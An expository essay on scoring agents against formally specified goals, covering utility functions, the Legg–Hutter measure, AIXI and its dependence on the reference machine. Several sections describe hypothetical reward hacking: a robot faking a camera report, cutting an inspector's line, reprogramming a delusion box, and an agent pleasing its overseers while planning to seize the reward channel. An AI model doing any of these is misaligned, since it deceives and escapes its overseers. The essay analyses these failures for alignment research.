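# Measuring how well an agent achieves a formally specified goal

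## What is being measured: goals, rewards and proxies

People mostly state their goals in words, but a goal can also be *formally specified* as a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. The function alone determines how good an outcome is, so no judge is needed. Measuring how well an agent achieves such a goal means calculating a score for the agent from the goal and a description of the world in which it acts. Most of the tools for this come from decision theory. Frank Ramsey in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, formalized the idea that a rational agent acts to maximize the average value of such a function. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted this idea to define what a program is supposed to do.

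The people who run an agent seldom see the outcome they care about. They see a sensor reading, a test result or a running total of rewards, any of which can be high while the goal goes unmet. A toy case with one robot and three actions shows the problem and is small enough to compute by hand.

### The diamond robot

A robot works in a closed room with a press, a table and a camera that points at the table. Its owner wants a diamond to exist when the robot stops. The camera reports either "diamond" or "no diamond", and it errs 10% of the time. The robot gets one action:

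- *Make*: it runs the press, which yields a diamond with probability 0.8.
- *Photo*: it puts a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. The camera then always reports a diamond, and there is none.
- *Wait*: it does nothing.

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Soares (2015) uses diamond as a deliberately simple goal. In a separate example, he describes an agent that earns reward for smiling faces on a video feed and props a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera.

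The robot is the *agent*. Its internal workings don't matter here, because *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) counts as an agent any physical thing that one wishes to view in terms of what it perceives and does. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including the parts it cannot observe. Here that means the press, the table, the diamond if there is one, and the camera. Photo is possible because the camera is part of the environment. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for everything it may have observed. For example, a thermostat has a policy of heating below 19 degrees. The robot acts once and observes nothing beforehand, so its policy is either a single action or a random choice between actions, such as a coin flip between Make and Photo.

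An *interaction history* is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations, for instance Make followed by "no diamond". A *world history* is the sequence of states that the environment passes through, observed or not, for instance carbon sitting in the press, a stone forming, and the stone lying on the table. The same interaction history can be consistent with several world histories. Make is followed by a report of "no diamond" if the press fails and the camera is right (probability 0.18) or if the press works and the camera is wrong (0.08), so a diamond is present in about 31% of the cases with that report. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives an everyday example. Hibbard cares about his dogs' happiness but can neither see nor hear them, so he judges it from his mental model of the house, and he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen.

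A *utility function* states a goal exactly by assigning a number to each outcome. The robot's is $U = 1$ if a diamond exists at the end and $U = 0$ otherwise. A *reward signal* is a number in the agent's observations, here $R = 1$ if the camera reports a diamond and $R = 0$ if it doesn't. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal because the two are usually correlated, as schools use exam marks in place of knowledge. The robot's reward is a proxy for the diamond. The agent doesn't have to receive the proxy, since the owner could instead judge success by the electricity meter on the press. *Expected utility* is the average utility of the outcomes a policy may produce, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket worth 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 3.

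### A score from outside the agent

Russell and Subramanian wanted to find the best program that a given machine can run, and for that they needed a definition of how well an agent does. Theirs has few parts. An environment $E$ has an initial state $X_0$, a function $f_e$ that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a function $f_p$ that gives the agent's observation from the current state. The policy $f$ turns the observations so far into an action. At each step, then,

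$$O(t) = f_p(X(t)), \qquad A(t) = f(O(0),\dots,O(t)), \qquad X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t)).$$

Started from $X_0$, these rules generate exactly one state history (a world history, in the terms above), which Russell and Subramanian write as $\text{effects}(f,E)$. The utility function takes whole state histories as its input, and the value of the policy is the utility of the history it generates:

$$V(f,E) = U(\text{effects}(f,E)).$$

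They place $U$ outside both the agent and the environment. $U$ defines the designer's problem, and the designer or another evaluator computes the score. The agent therefore need not observe $U$ or contain any representation of it. A machine that blindly presses the button for Make has an expected utility of 0.8, even though it has no concept of a diamond.

The paper's example is an automatic mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Its program runs a list of recognition routines in order, and when time runs out the machine acts on the best result it has. Suppose three routines have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Run in that order, the routines finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds. The sorter ends up with quality 0.2 half the time, 0.5 in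 30% of cases, and nothing in the rest, for a value of 0.25. Running the 5-second routine alone also gives 0.25, so the other two add nothing here. The designer calculates this value by summing over the possible deadlines, weighted by their probabilities, but the sorter's program contains neither the probabilities nor the sum.

The definition so far is deterministic, while the diamond robot faces chance. Russell and Subramanian deal with this by letting the designer hold a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments with a probability $p(E)$ for each, and by averaging:

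$$V(f,\mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\,V(f,E).$$

For the robot, four environments are enough, one for each combination of whether the press would work and whether the camera would err. If the two faults are independent, each environment's weight is the product of two probabilities, such as $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

| Environment | Weight | Make: U | Make: R | Photo: U | Photo: R | Wait: U | Wait: R |
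| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press works, camera right | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Press works, camera errs | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Press fails, camera right | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Press fails, camera errs | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected value** | | **0.8** | **0.74** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **0.1** |

Make ranks first by expected utility, and Photo and Wait tie at zero. Photo ranks first by expected reward, followed by Make and then Wait. The coin flip between Make and Photo has an expected utility of 0.4 and an expected reward of 0.87, so on average it produces half as many diamonds as Make alone but earns more reward.

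Without Photo, the reward is a perfectly good proxy. For Make and Wait, expected reward is exactly $0.1 + 0.8 \times$ expected utility, so anything that raises one raises the other, and the camera's 10% error rate doesn't change the ranking. When Photo is available, a better camera doesn't help. If the press works with probability $p$ and the camera errs with probability $e$, Photo earns 1 whatever the values of $p$ and $e$, while Make earns $(1-e)p + e(1-p)$. For any camera that is right more often than wrong, Make's reward reaches 1 only if neither device ever fails.

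If the reward depends only on the camera's report, the owner cannot choose rewards for the two reports that rank Make above both Wait and Photo. Ranking Make above Wait requires a higher reward for "diamond" than for "no diamond", because Make produces the "diamond" report more often than Wait does. Ranking Make above Photo requires the opposite, because Photo never produces the "no diamond" report.

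### Why anyone scores by reward

Photo is a case of *wireheading*, which means raising the reward signal by acting on the signal or its sensors instead of achieving the goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses chess as an example. An agent that maximises a utility function over board states tries to reach a winning position, whereas an agent that maximises reward tries to make its sensors report one. The paper acknowledges that the designer of the utility agent still has the problem of specifying the utility function.

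Rewards are used partly because an agent with a built-in goal would have only that goal. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* raises this objection and instead adds a channel through which the environment sends a number indicating how good the current situation is. The agent receives this number as part of what it perceives. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence rests on this choice, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defines universal intelligence as expected cumulative reward. The setting also allows other choices. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes reward an optional part of each observation and lets utility be a function of the whole interaction history.

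There is also a more principled defence. The *reward hypothesis*, due to the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. If so, the difference between $U$ and $R$ might look like a matter of bookkeeping. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the hypothesis requires. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories and impose von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions:

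- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function $U$ whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. This is the usual justification for scoring an agent by the average of $U$ rather than, say, its worst case. Breaking the utility into rewards that depend only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, about how putting one more step in front of two histories scales the preference between them.

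The theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists for any goal that meets the five conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward a particular camera computes is suitable. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between a reward that the agent can compute from its own observations and one that an outside observer supplies, and they allow that observer to see more than the agent does. If the owner inspects the table and gives a reward of 1 only for a real diamond, reward and utility coincide and Photo gets no reward. The reward hypothesis is most plausible when an outside observer supplies the reward, but then somebody has already evaluated the outcome.

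### Three questions for any measure

One way to measure how well an agent achieves a goal is to write the preferences down as a utility function and compute the expected utility of running the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that this doesn't specify which worlds count as possible, how much weight each one gets, or how a given world determines the agent's score.

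The diamond robot example specifies the possible worlds, their weights and how each world is scored, and changing any of these changes the result. If we add a world in which a courier leaves a diamond on the table, Wait no longer scores zero. If we change the weights so that the press works 30% of the time, Make's score drops from 0.8 to 0.3. If we score each world by the camera's report, Photo scores highest.

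Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prediction problem gives a full set of answers, and Soares goes through them in this order. The task is to predict a sequence one bit at a time. The possible worlds are all the computer programs that could be printing the sequence. In each world, the predictor's score depends on the probabilities it gave to the bits that appeared. The weights follow a *simplicity prior*, under which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Soares explains that the weights need care because, if a single world had all the weight, the top scores would go to predictors with that world hard-coded into them, and the measure would not test learning. The robot's table has a mild form of this defect, since all four of its worlds contain the same press with the same button.

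Soares and Fallenstein agree with Russell and Subramanian that the score has to depend on what happens in the environment, not only on what the agent observes. If the goal involved real diamonds, the evaluator would also need a way to recognise a diamond in a physical description of the world, which is itself a hard problem.

### An exact goal can be the wrong goal

The definition of $V$ doesn't require $U$ to describe a sensible goal. The robot's utility function assigns 1 to both a speck of diamond dust and a diamond the size of a fist. It also assigns 1 if the press sets the building on fire, as long as there is a diamond at the end. The function is exact in these cases, but it doesn't match what the owner had in mind.

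Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a system built to cure cancer that does so by stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnapping test subjects. Its designers may have wanted a cure without anything bad happening along the way, but that condition depends on shared human knowledge that nobody wrote into the goal. The system would therefore correctly score very well on the goal as written. Comparing $R$ with $U$ can expose a robot that photographs diamonds, but it can't expose a badly chosen $U$, because $U$ is the standard against which everything else is scored.

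Writing an exact goal also forces people to make decisions they may never have made. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that should be safe, punctual and sparing with energy. A single utility function for it needs a rate of exchange between minutes of delay and risk of a crash, and most passengers could not name theirs. Completeness also requires either a preference or indifference between every possible pair of options, even when the two don't compare (Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy). Having no view is different from being indifferent, but a utility function cannot represent it, because it assigns both options numbers, and either one number is larger or they are equal.

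## Scoring by reward received: the Legg–Hutter measure and its limits

The best-known formal score for agents in general depends only on the reward they receive. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence informally as the ability to reach goals in many different environments, then turned that definition into an equation phrase by phrase. They also examined more than 70 other definitions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still reviews theirs as a candidate for a universal definition.

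Legg and Hutter express goals as rewards because they did not want to assume that machines would understand instructions any better than rats do. Experimenters cannot explain to a rat what it is supposed to do in a maze, so they give it food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter mention a drawback known from animal research, that an animal that fails may be unable to solve the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

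### Building the sum

In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any interaction history, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" in every round. An agent that keeps count of the results will switch to another guess if the coins are biased enough to make that guess right more often.

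A policy's success is its total reward, but totals depend on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds experimenting at an average of 0.2 and earns 1 per round from then on. After 100 rounds the experimenter is behind by 36 to 90. It draws level at round 640 and leads ever after. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor per round, but with a factor of 0.95 an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and whatever factor one picks, some task needs a longer plan. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so that the plain total is always finite:

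$$V(\pi,\mu) = \mathbf{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\Big) \le 1.$$

The coin game qualifies if the prize for a correct guess is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the next, and so on. Always saying "one" is then worth 0.5, and always saying "none" is worth 0.25. Each environment now has its own balance between early and late success, so there is no global setting to choose.

The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. Without that restriction most environments would have no finite description, and no computer could run them. The environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can state the odds of a fair coin toss, even though no program can predict the result. Legg and Hutter also argue that no known law of physics breaks the restriction.

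There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58, but 58 would be marked wrong in an intelligence test. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that favor simple explanations score better on average.

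*Kolmogorov complexity* turns "simple" into a number. Pick one universal computer $T$, the *reference machine*, which can run any program. The complexity of a string $x$ is the length $\ell(p)$, in bits, of the shortest program $p$ that makes $T$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : T(p) = x\}.$$

A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a trillion, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. For environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable ones and take the complexity of the number as $K(\mu)$. The weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which is the simplicity prior from Solomonoff's prediction problem, now spread over environments that respond to what the agent does. The *universal intelligence* of a policy is the weighted sum

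$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu).$$

For a toy case, suppose that only two environments matter and that their shortest programs have 2 and 3 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/8. Policy A earns 0.9 in the 2-bit environment and 0.2 in the 3-bit one. Policy B earns 0.5 and 0.8. Then

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac14(0.9) + \tfrac18(0.2) = 0.25, \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \tfrac14(0.5) + \tfrac18(0.8) = 0.225.$$

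A comes out ahead, although B has the better plain average (0.65 to 0.55).

An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. It can have many rules and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter try the measure on a few agents whose order seems obvious. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. An agent that just keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher. Its score rises if it remembers two rounds instead of one, and rises again if it plans two rounds ahead. Planning helps, for instance, on a playground slide where resting at the bottom in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives $2^{-k}$. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five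 times as much reward as resting for two rounds, but an agent that looks only at the next reward never climbs on purpose.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The measure grew out of AIXI, the policy that maximises $\Upsilon$, which Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that observation in that environment. In the toy case, the 2-bit environment starts with odds of 2 to 1 over the 3-bit one. If the first observation has probability 0.1 in the 2-bit environment and 0.8 in the 3-bit one, the odds become 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, calculated over every possible response and assuming that it keeps choosing well. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because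 it tries an unfamiliar action when the expected reward from what it may learn exceeds the reward it expects to give up by trying it.

No policy achieves a higher weighted sum than AIXI, but that doesn't make AIXI the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, asks "Yes or no?" about each one, and gives the note to any player who says yes. After a dozen notes, any sensible player says yes, but at the thirteenth the man shoots players who do. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

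Nobody can build AIXI or compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can calculate $K$ for every string. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces a given string would require knowing which shorter programs ever finish running, and no general method can determine that. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include both inventors of the measure, therefore uses the score as a conceptual scale rather than something to calculate. It places AIXI at the top of the scale, with human-level AI and superintelligence somewhere below.

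*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, also attains maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence because its behavior converges to AIXI's as the interaction goes on. Convergence alone is not enough to show this, at least for the 2007 measure. If total reward can't exceed 1, the amount still to be earned after round $t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows. Two policies can therefore eventually behave identically and still differ by nearly the whole score because of what they did in the first few rounds.

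### Dependence on the reference machine

All of these numbers depend on $T$. On another reference machine the toy environments might need 3 and 2 bits instead of 2 and 3. The environments and the policies stay the same, but now B leads by 0.2625 to 0.1625. Add a policy C that can tell from its first observation where it is, at no cost, and then copies whichever of A and B does better there:

| Policy | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Υ with programs of 2 and 3 bits | Υ with programs of 3 and 2 bits |
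| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.2625 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.3125 |

C scores highest on both machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, just as it makes little difference to C.

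They had some reason for optimism, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, and if the interpreter has $c$ bits, no string's complexity rises by more than $c$. A program that only predicts therefore makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers. An agent, however, may never recover from an early mistake, and a rise of $c$ bits can still reduce a weight by a factor of $2^c$, which is 1,024 for ten bits.

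Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage this can do. They use discounted rewards, scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and that pays 0 forever after the first departure. They then choose a reference machine on which this trap has a very short program, so that the odds of the trap against the ordinary mixture are 1 to $\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. They call the resulting weights a *dogmatic prior*.

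An AIXI with this prior never learns that the trap isn't real. While it follows $\pi$, the trap and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence shifts the odds between them. If it deviates, its expected reward is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the probability that there is no trap times the maximum reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is about 0.0099, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as the expected reward from $\pi$ stays above 0.01. If the task is to predict bits and $\pi$ gets every third bit right, AIXI gets only a third right, while random guessing would get half.

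AIXI can therefore be nearly the worst agent by this measure. If we fix the machine that defines $\Upsilon$ and give AIXI a suitable dogmatic prior, its score comes as close as we like to the lowest attainable one. We can get a similar result by fixing AIXI and choosing the machine that defines $\Upsilon$. Once we know AIXI's first action, we can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, and agents that start with a different action score at least $1-\varepsilon$. Policy C was safe in the toy case because it could explore before any reward was at stake, but in this environment the first action determines all later reward.

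Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum on some machine. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is even a machine on which all policies tie. Its programs begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and every sequence of actions scores the same when averaged over all the scramblings.

There is no accepted definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to exclude these machines on the grounds that nobody would choose them, even though Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring short interpreters doesn't solve the problem either. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a seven-bit interpreter is enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. The interpreter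 in the opposite direction may have to be long, since it has to describe $\pi$ and the trap, but whether it counts as long depends on the starting machine, which someone has to pick.

Better exploration helps the agent but does not fix the measure, because the agent's score still depends on $T$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Such an agent will eventually test a dogma, though it may walk into a real trap in the process.

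Occam's razor has critics too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the razor as a reason for the weights. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges a related complaint, that an average over all computable worlds may have little to do with usefulness in ours, and suggests changing the reference machine to slightly favour more relevant worlds. That seems reasonable, but the choice of $T$ then reflects an assumption about which worlds matter, and people with different assumptions will get different rankings.

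### A version that runs on a computer

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a sample of programs. If a coin toss determines each bit, a given program of $n$ bits appears with probability $2^{-n}$. This is already its weight in the sum, so the plain average of an agent's rewards over the sampled programs estimates its score. They used BF, a programming language with eight instructions, as the reference machine and added an instruction for random symbols. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also dropped the cap on total reward and used rewards from −100 to +100 over episodes of fixed length. One bit in each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0.

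Most agents were tested on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the random agent scored lowest. An agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations scored higher, followed by three versions of a standard learning algorithm. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest, but it learned slowly and did not come first in shorter episodes.

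The agents finished in the order Legg and Veness had expected, which is reassuring, though there was little else to check the result against. The order also stayed the same under changes to the number of symbols on the tape and to the way the program outputs the reward. But these are small variations on BF, the only reference machine they tried. They count it in their favour that they got this result with the first machine they tried. Their experiment suggests that an ordinary reference machine gives sensible results for ordinary learning algorithms, which is compatible with everything Leike and Hutter proved.

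### Taking over the input channel

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, $\Upsilon$ would still be a sum of rewards, which Soares argues is the wrong thing to add up. His agent with the photograph of smiling faces in front of its camera would get the maximum score. He expects the same kind of behavior from high scorers in general, because the score measures skill at getting rewards to appear in the input, and seizing control of the input is often the best way to do that.

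Different world histories can produce the same observations, and some are easier to bring about than the goal. An agent that maximises reward will choose the easiest one it can find, so it achieves the goal only when doing so is the easiest way to produce the right observations. Better sensors make deception harder but do not rule it out, because the agent only has to arrange what the sensors can detect. Soares compares the result to a Potemkin village, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

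Designers also cannot list the shortcuts in advance. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary search was supposed to design an oscillator. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Its output oscillated as required, but the circuit did not generate the oscillation itself.

Human overseers could hand out the rewards themselves and penalise any attempt at tampering, which Soares thinks would work for a time. A capable agent that had learned who controls the reward would keep its overseers happy while it looked for a way to take the reward channel from them permanently. Wyeth and Hutter, who work on extending AIXI, similarly write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward they chose.

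Soares concludes that no general patch exists as long as rewards come from the senses. Part of this conclusion follows from logic, because if two courses of events give an agent identical observations, any reward computed from those observations is also identical, so no reward rule can favour the real diamond over a perfect fake. Whether an agent can produce a perfect fake is an empirical question, and Soares gives examples and judges that nobody could guarantee that it can't.

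Soares's inference from a high $\Upsilon$ to a habit of fooling cameras is less secure. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe contributes at most $2^{-1000}$ to the sum, and a room with a robot, a press and a camera probably takes more bits than that. An agent could therefore leave that room's camera alone and lose almost none of its score. Soares must also assume that an agent that is good at earning reward in many simple environments will use the same skills in complicated ones. This holds for AIXI, which maximises expected reward wherever it is, but for any other agent it is likely and would need testing.

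### Folding the goal into the environment

Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that what counts as reward is an interpretation of the universe's state. If the agent had complete control over that interpretation, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They accept that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but they consider it sufficient for their purposes to fold the goal system into the environment.

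This reply is stronger than it may look. For any goal that a program can evaluate from the state of the world, another program can simulate the world, evaluate the goal and send the agent the result as its reward, scaled so that the total stays below 1. That program is a computable environment, so the sum already includes it, and in it reward and goal coincide exactly. The point about identical observations does not apply there, because the agent observes its reward, which differs between the real diamond and the fake.

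David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that maximising reward in a rich environment is sufficient to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location, but it needs no separate objective for any of these. If they are right, a measure that counts only reward reflects every ability that matters for getting it, and separate tests of those abilities would add little.

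But their thesis is about what pursuing reward produces in an agent, not about whether a high reward means the designer got what they wanted. If anything, it strengthens Soares's case, since a squirrel that can mislead its rivals has the kind of skill an agent would need to mislead an overseer.

Folding gives an accurate score if the agent cannot influence how the goal system computes or delivers the reward, except by changing the thing the goal is about. The diamond robot shows what happens otherwise. Suppose again that an inspector, not the camera, decides the reward, so that reward and utility coincide for Make and Photo. The robot now has another action, *Rewire*, which tries to cut the inspector's line and send the robot the 1. This works with probability $q$ and earns nothing if it fails. There is no diamond in either case, so Rewire has an expected utility of 0 and an expected reward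 of $q$.

If $q = 0$, folding is perfect. If $q = 0.5$, reward still correctly ranks Make first, but it puts Rewire well above Wait although neither produces a diamond. Once $q$ exceeds 0.8, the reliability of the press, Rewire comes first. A trial with a clumsy robot would therefore show that the reward picks out the right action, but with a more skilful robot in the same room and the same inspector, it would pick out the wrong one. The inspector judges correctly in every case, so the error arises only in the delivery.

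The definition of $\Upsilon$ does not exclude Rewire. A simulated room in which the robot can cut the line is as computable as one in which it can't, and in both $V$ adds up the numbers that arrive. The formalism does protect the last link, because the environment's program runs separately from the agent and the agent cannot tamper with the channel between them. This protection is absent when the agent is physically part of its environment. Everything before the last link, including the inspector, the line and the camera, belongs to the environment, where the agent's actions can affect it.

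## Choosing what the goal is a function of

Cutting the inspector's line raises the agent's Legg–Hutter score because the score adds up the rewards the agent receives. A designer can avoid this by making the goal a function of something other than those rewards. The main alternatives are the interaction history, the state of the environment and the whole world history, and each requires more of the evaluator than the one before.

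| The goal is a function of | Example for the diamond robot | What an evaluator needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current reward | The number arriving now is 1 | The agent's input |
| Interaction history | The robot chose Make and the camera then reported a diamond | A log of actions and observations |
| State of the environment | There is a diamond on the table | Access to the room, or a model of it |
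| World history | A diamond came into existence and the press never caught fire | The whole course of events, or a model of it |

A function of the current reward can express the fewest goals, since any two situations that give the same reward count as equally good. A function of the world history can express every goal the others can, if the agent's inputs and actions count as events in the world.

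### Reward agents and utility agents

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter put the contrast between reward and state into two formulas in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent takes one action $a$. It believes that state $s$ will follow with probability $B(s\mid a)$ and that it will receive reward $r$ in that state with probability $B(r\mid s)$. A *reward agent* chooses the action that maximises

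$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\Big(\sum_{r}r\,B(r\mid s)\Big),$$

while a *utility agent* with utility function $u$ chooses the action that maximises

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s).$$

For the diamond robot, the state has to include whether there is a diamond and whether a picture covers the lens. The reward agent then values Make at 0.74 and Photo at 1, so it covers the lens. The utility agent values Make at 0.8 and Photo at 0, so it runs the press. Since $r$ doesn't appear in $V_u$, the utility agent gains nothing by changing $r$.

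These numbers match the ones the owner got by scoring the robot from outside only because the robot's beliefs are correct. $B$ describes what the agent believes, and neither formula requires those beliefs to be correct.

Making utility a function of the state doesn't rule out wireheading either, because the state includes the sensors. If the owner carelessly sets $u(s)=1$ whenever the camera's display reads "diamond", utility is still a function of the state, and Photo maximises it. Everitt and Hutter therefore separate the condition of the sensors from the rest of the state, which they call the *inner state*, and show that a utility function of the inner state alone gives no incentive to tamper. They also prove an approximate version. If tampering can change the utility of a state by at most $\varepsilon$, it can change the expected utility of an action by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$,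 the robot might give up at most a 5% chance of a diamond for a faked report.

In practice, the agent evaluates $u$ itself, using its own internal representation of the state. If that representation is a neural network whose contents the designers can't read, they may not know how to write even a simple $u$.

### The delusion box

An agent that has a built-in goal and receives no reward can still prefer to fool itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, which sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts. One goes to the environment, and the other is a program $d$ that the box runs on the environment's output $o^e$, so the agent observes $d(o^e)$. The box at first passes observations through unchanged, and the agent can reprogram it at every step.

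They compared four versions of an idealised agent modelled on AIXI, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | A sequence of observations that counts as success, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the shortest such sequence |
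| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because the box hides the information it wants |

Initially the agents aren't sure that there is a box. Let $p$ be the reinforcement-learning agent's probability that there is one, and $\bar r$ the average reward it can expect from honest work if there is. Trying to use the box is worth at least $p$. Honest work is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if we generously assume a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

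$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For a robot that earns an average of 0.74 by honest work, the threshold is about 0.79.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence in the box before turning to it, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If three observations are enough to count as success and bringing them about honestly takes ten steps, the agent turns to the box once it gives the box a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or less than 1%. But the agent then no longer sees the world, because faking success means replacing its observations. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to fake the reward, which leaves the rest of each observation intact.

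Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The agent is an example of how a utility computed from observations need not favour self-deception. But it seeks information for its own sake, so it doesn't help an owner who wants a diamond.

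### Goals over interaction histories

The goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on observations. An early proposal on the forum LessWrong let utility depend on the whole sequence of actions and observations. Alex Mennen objected, in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, that this doesn't really solve the problem, because the function still depends only on what the agent can see.

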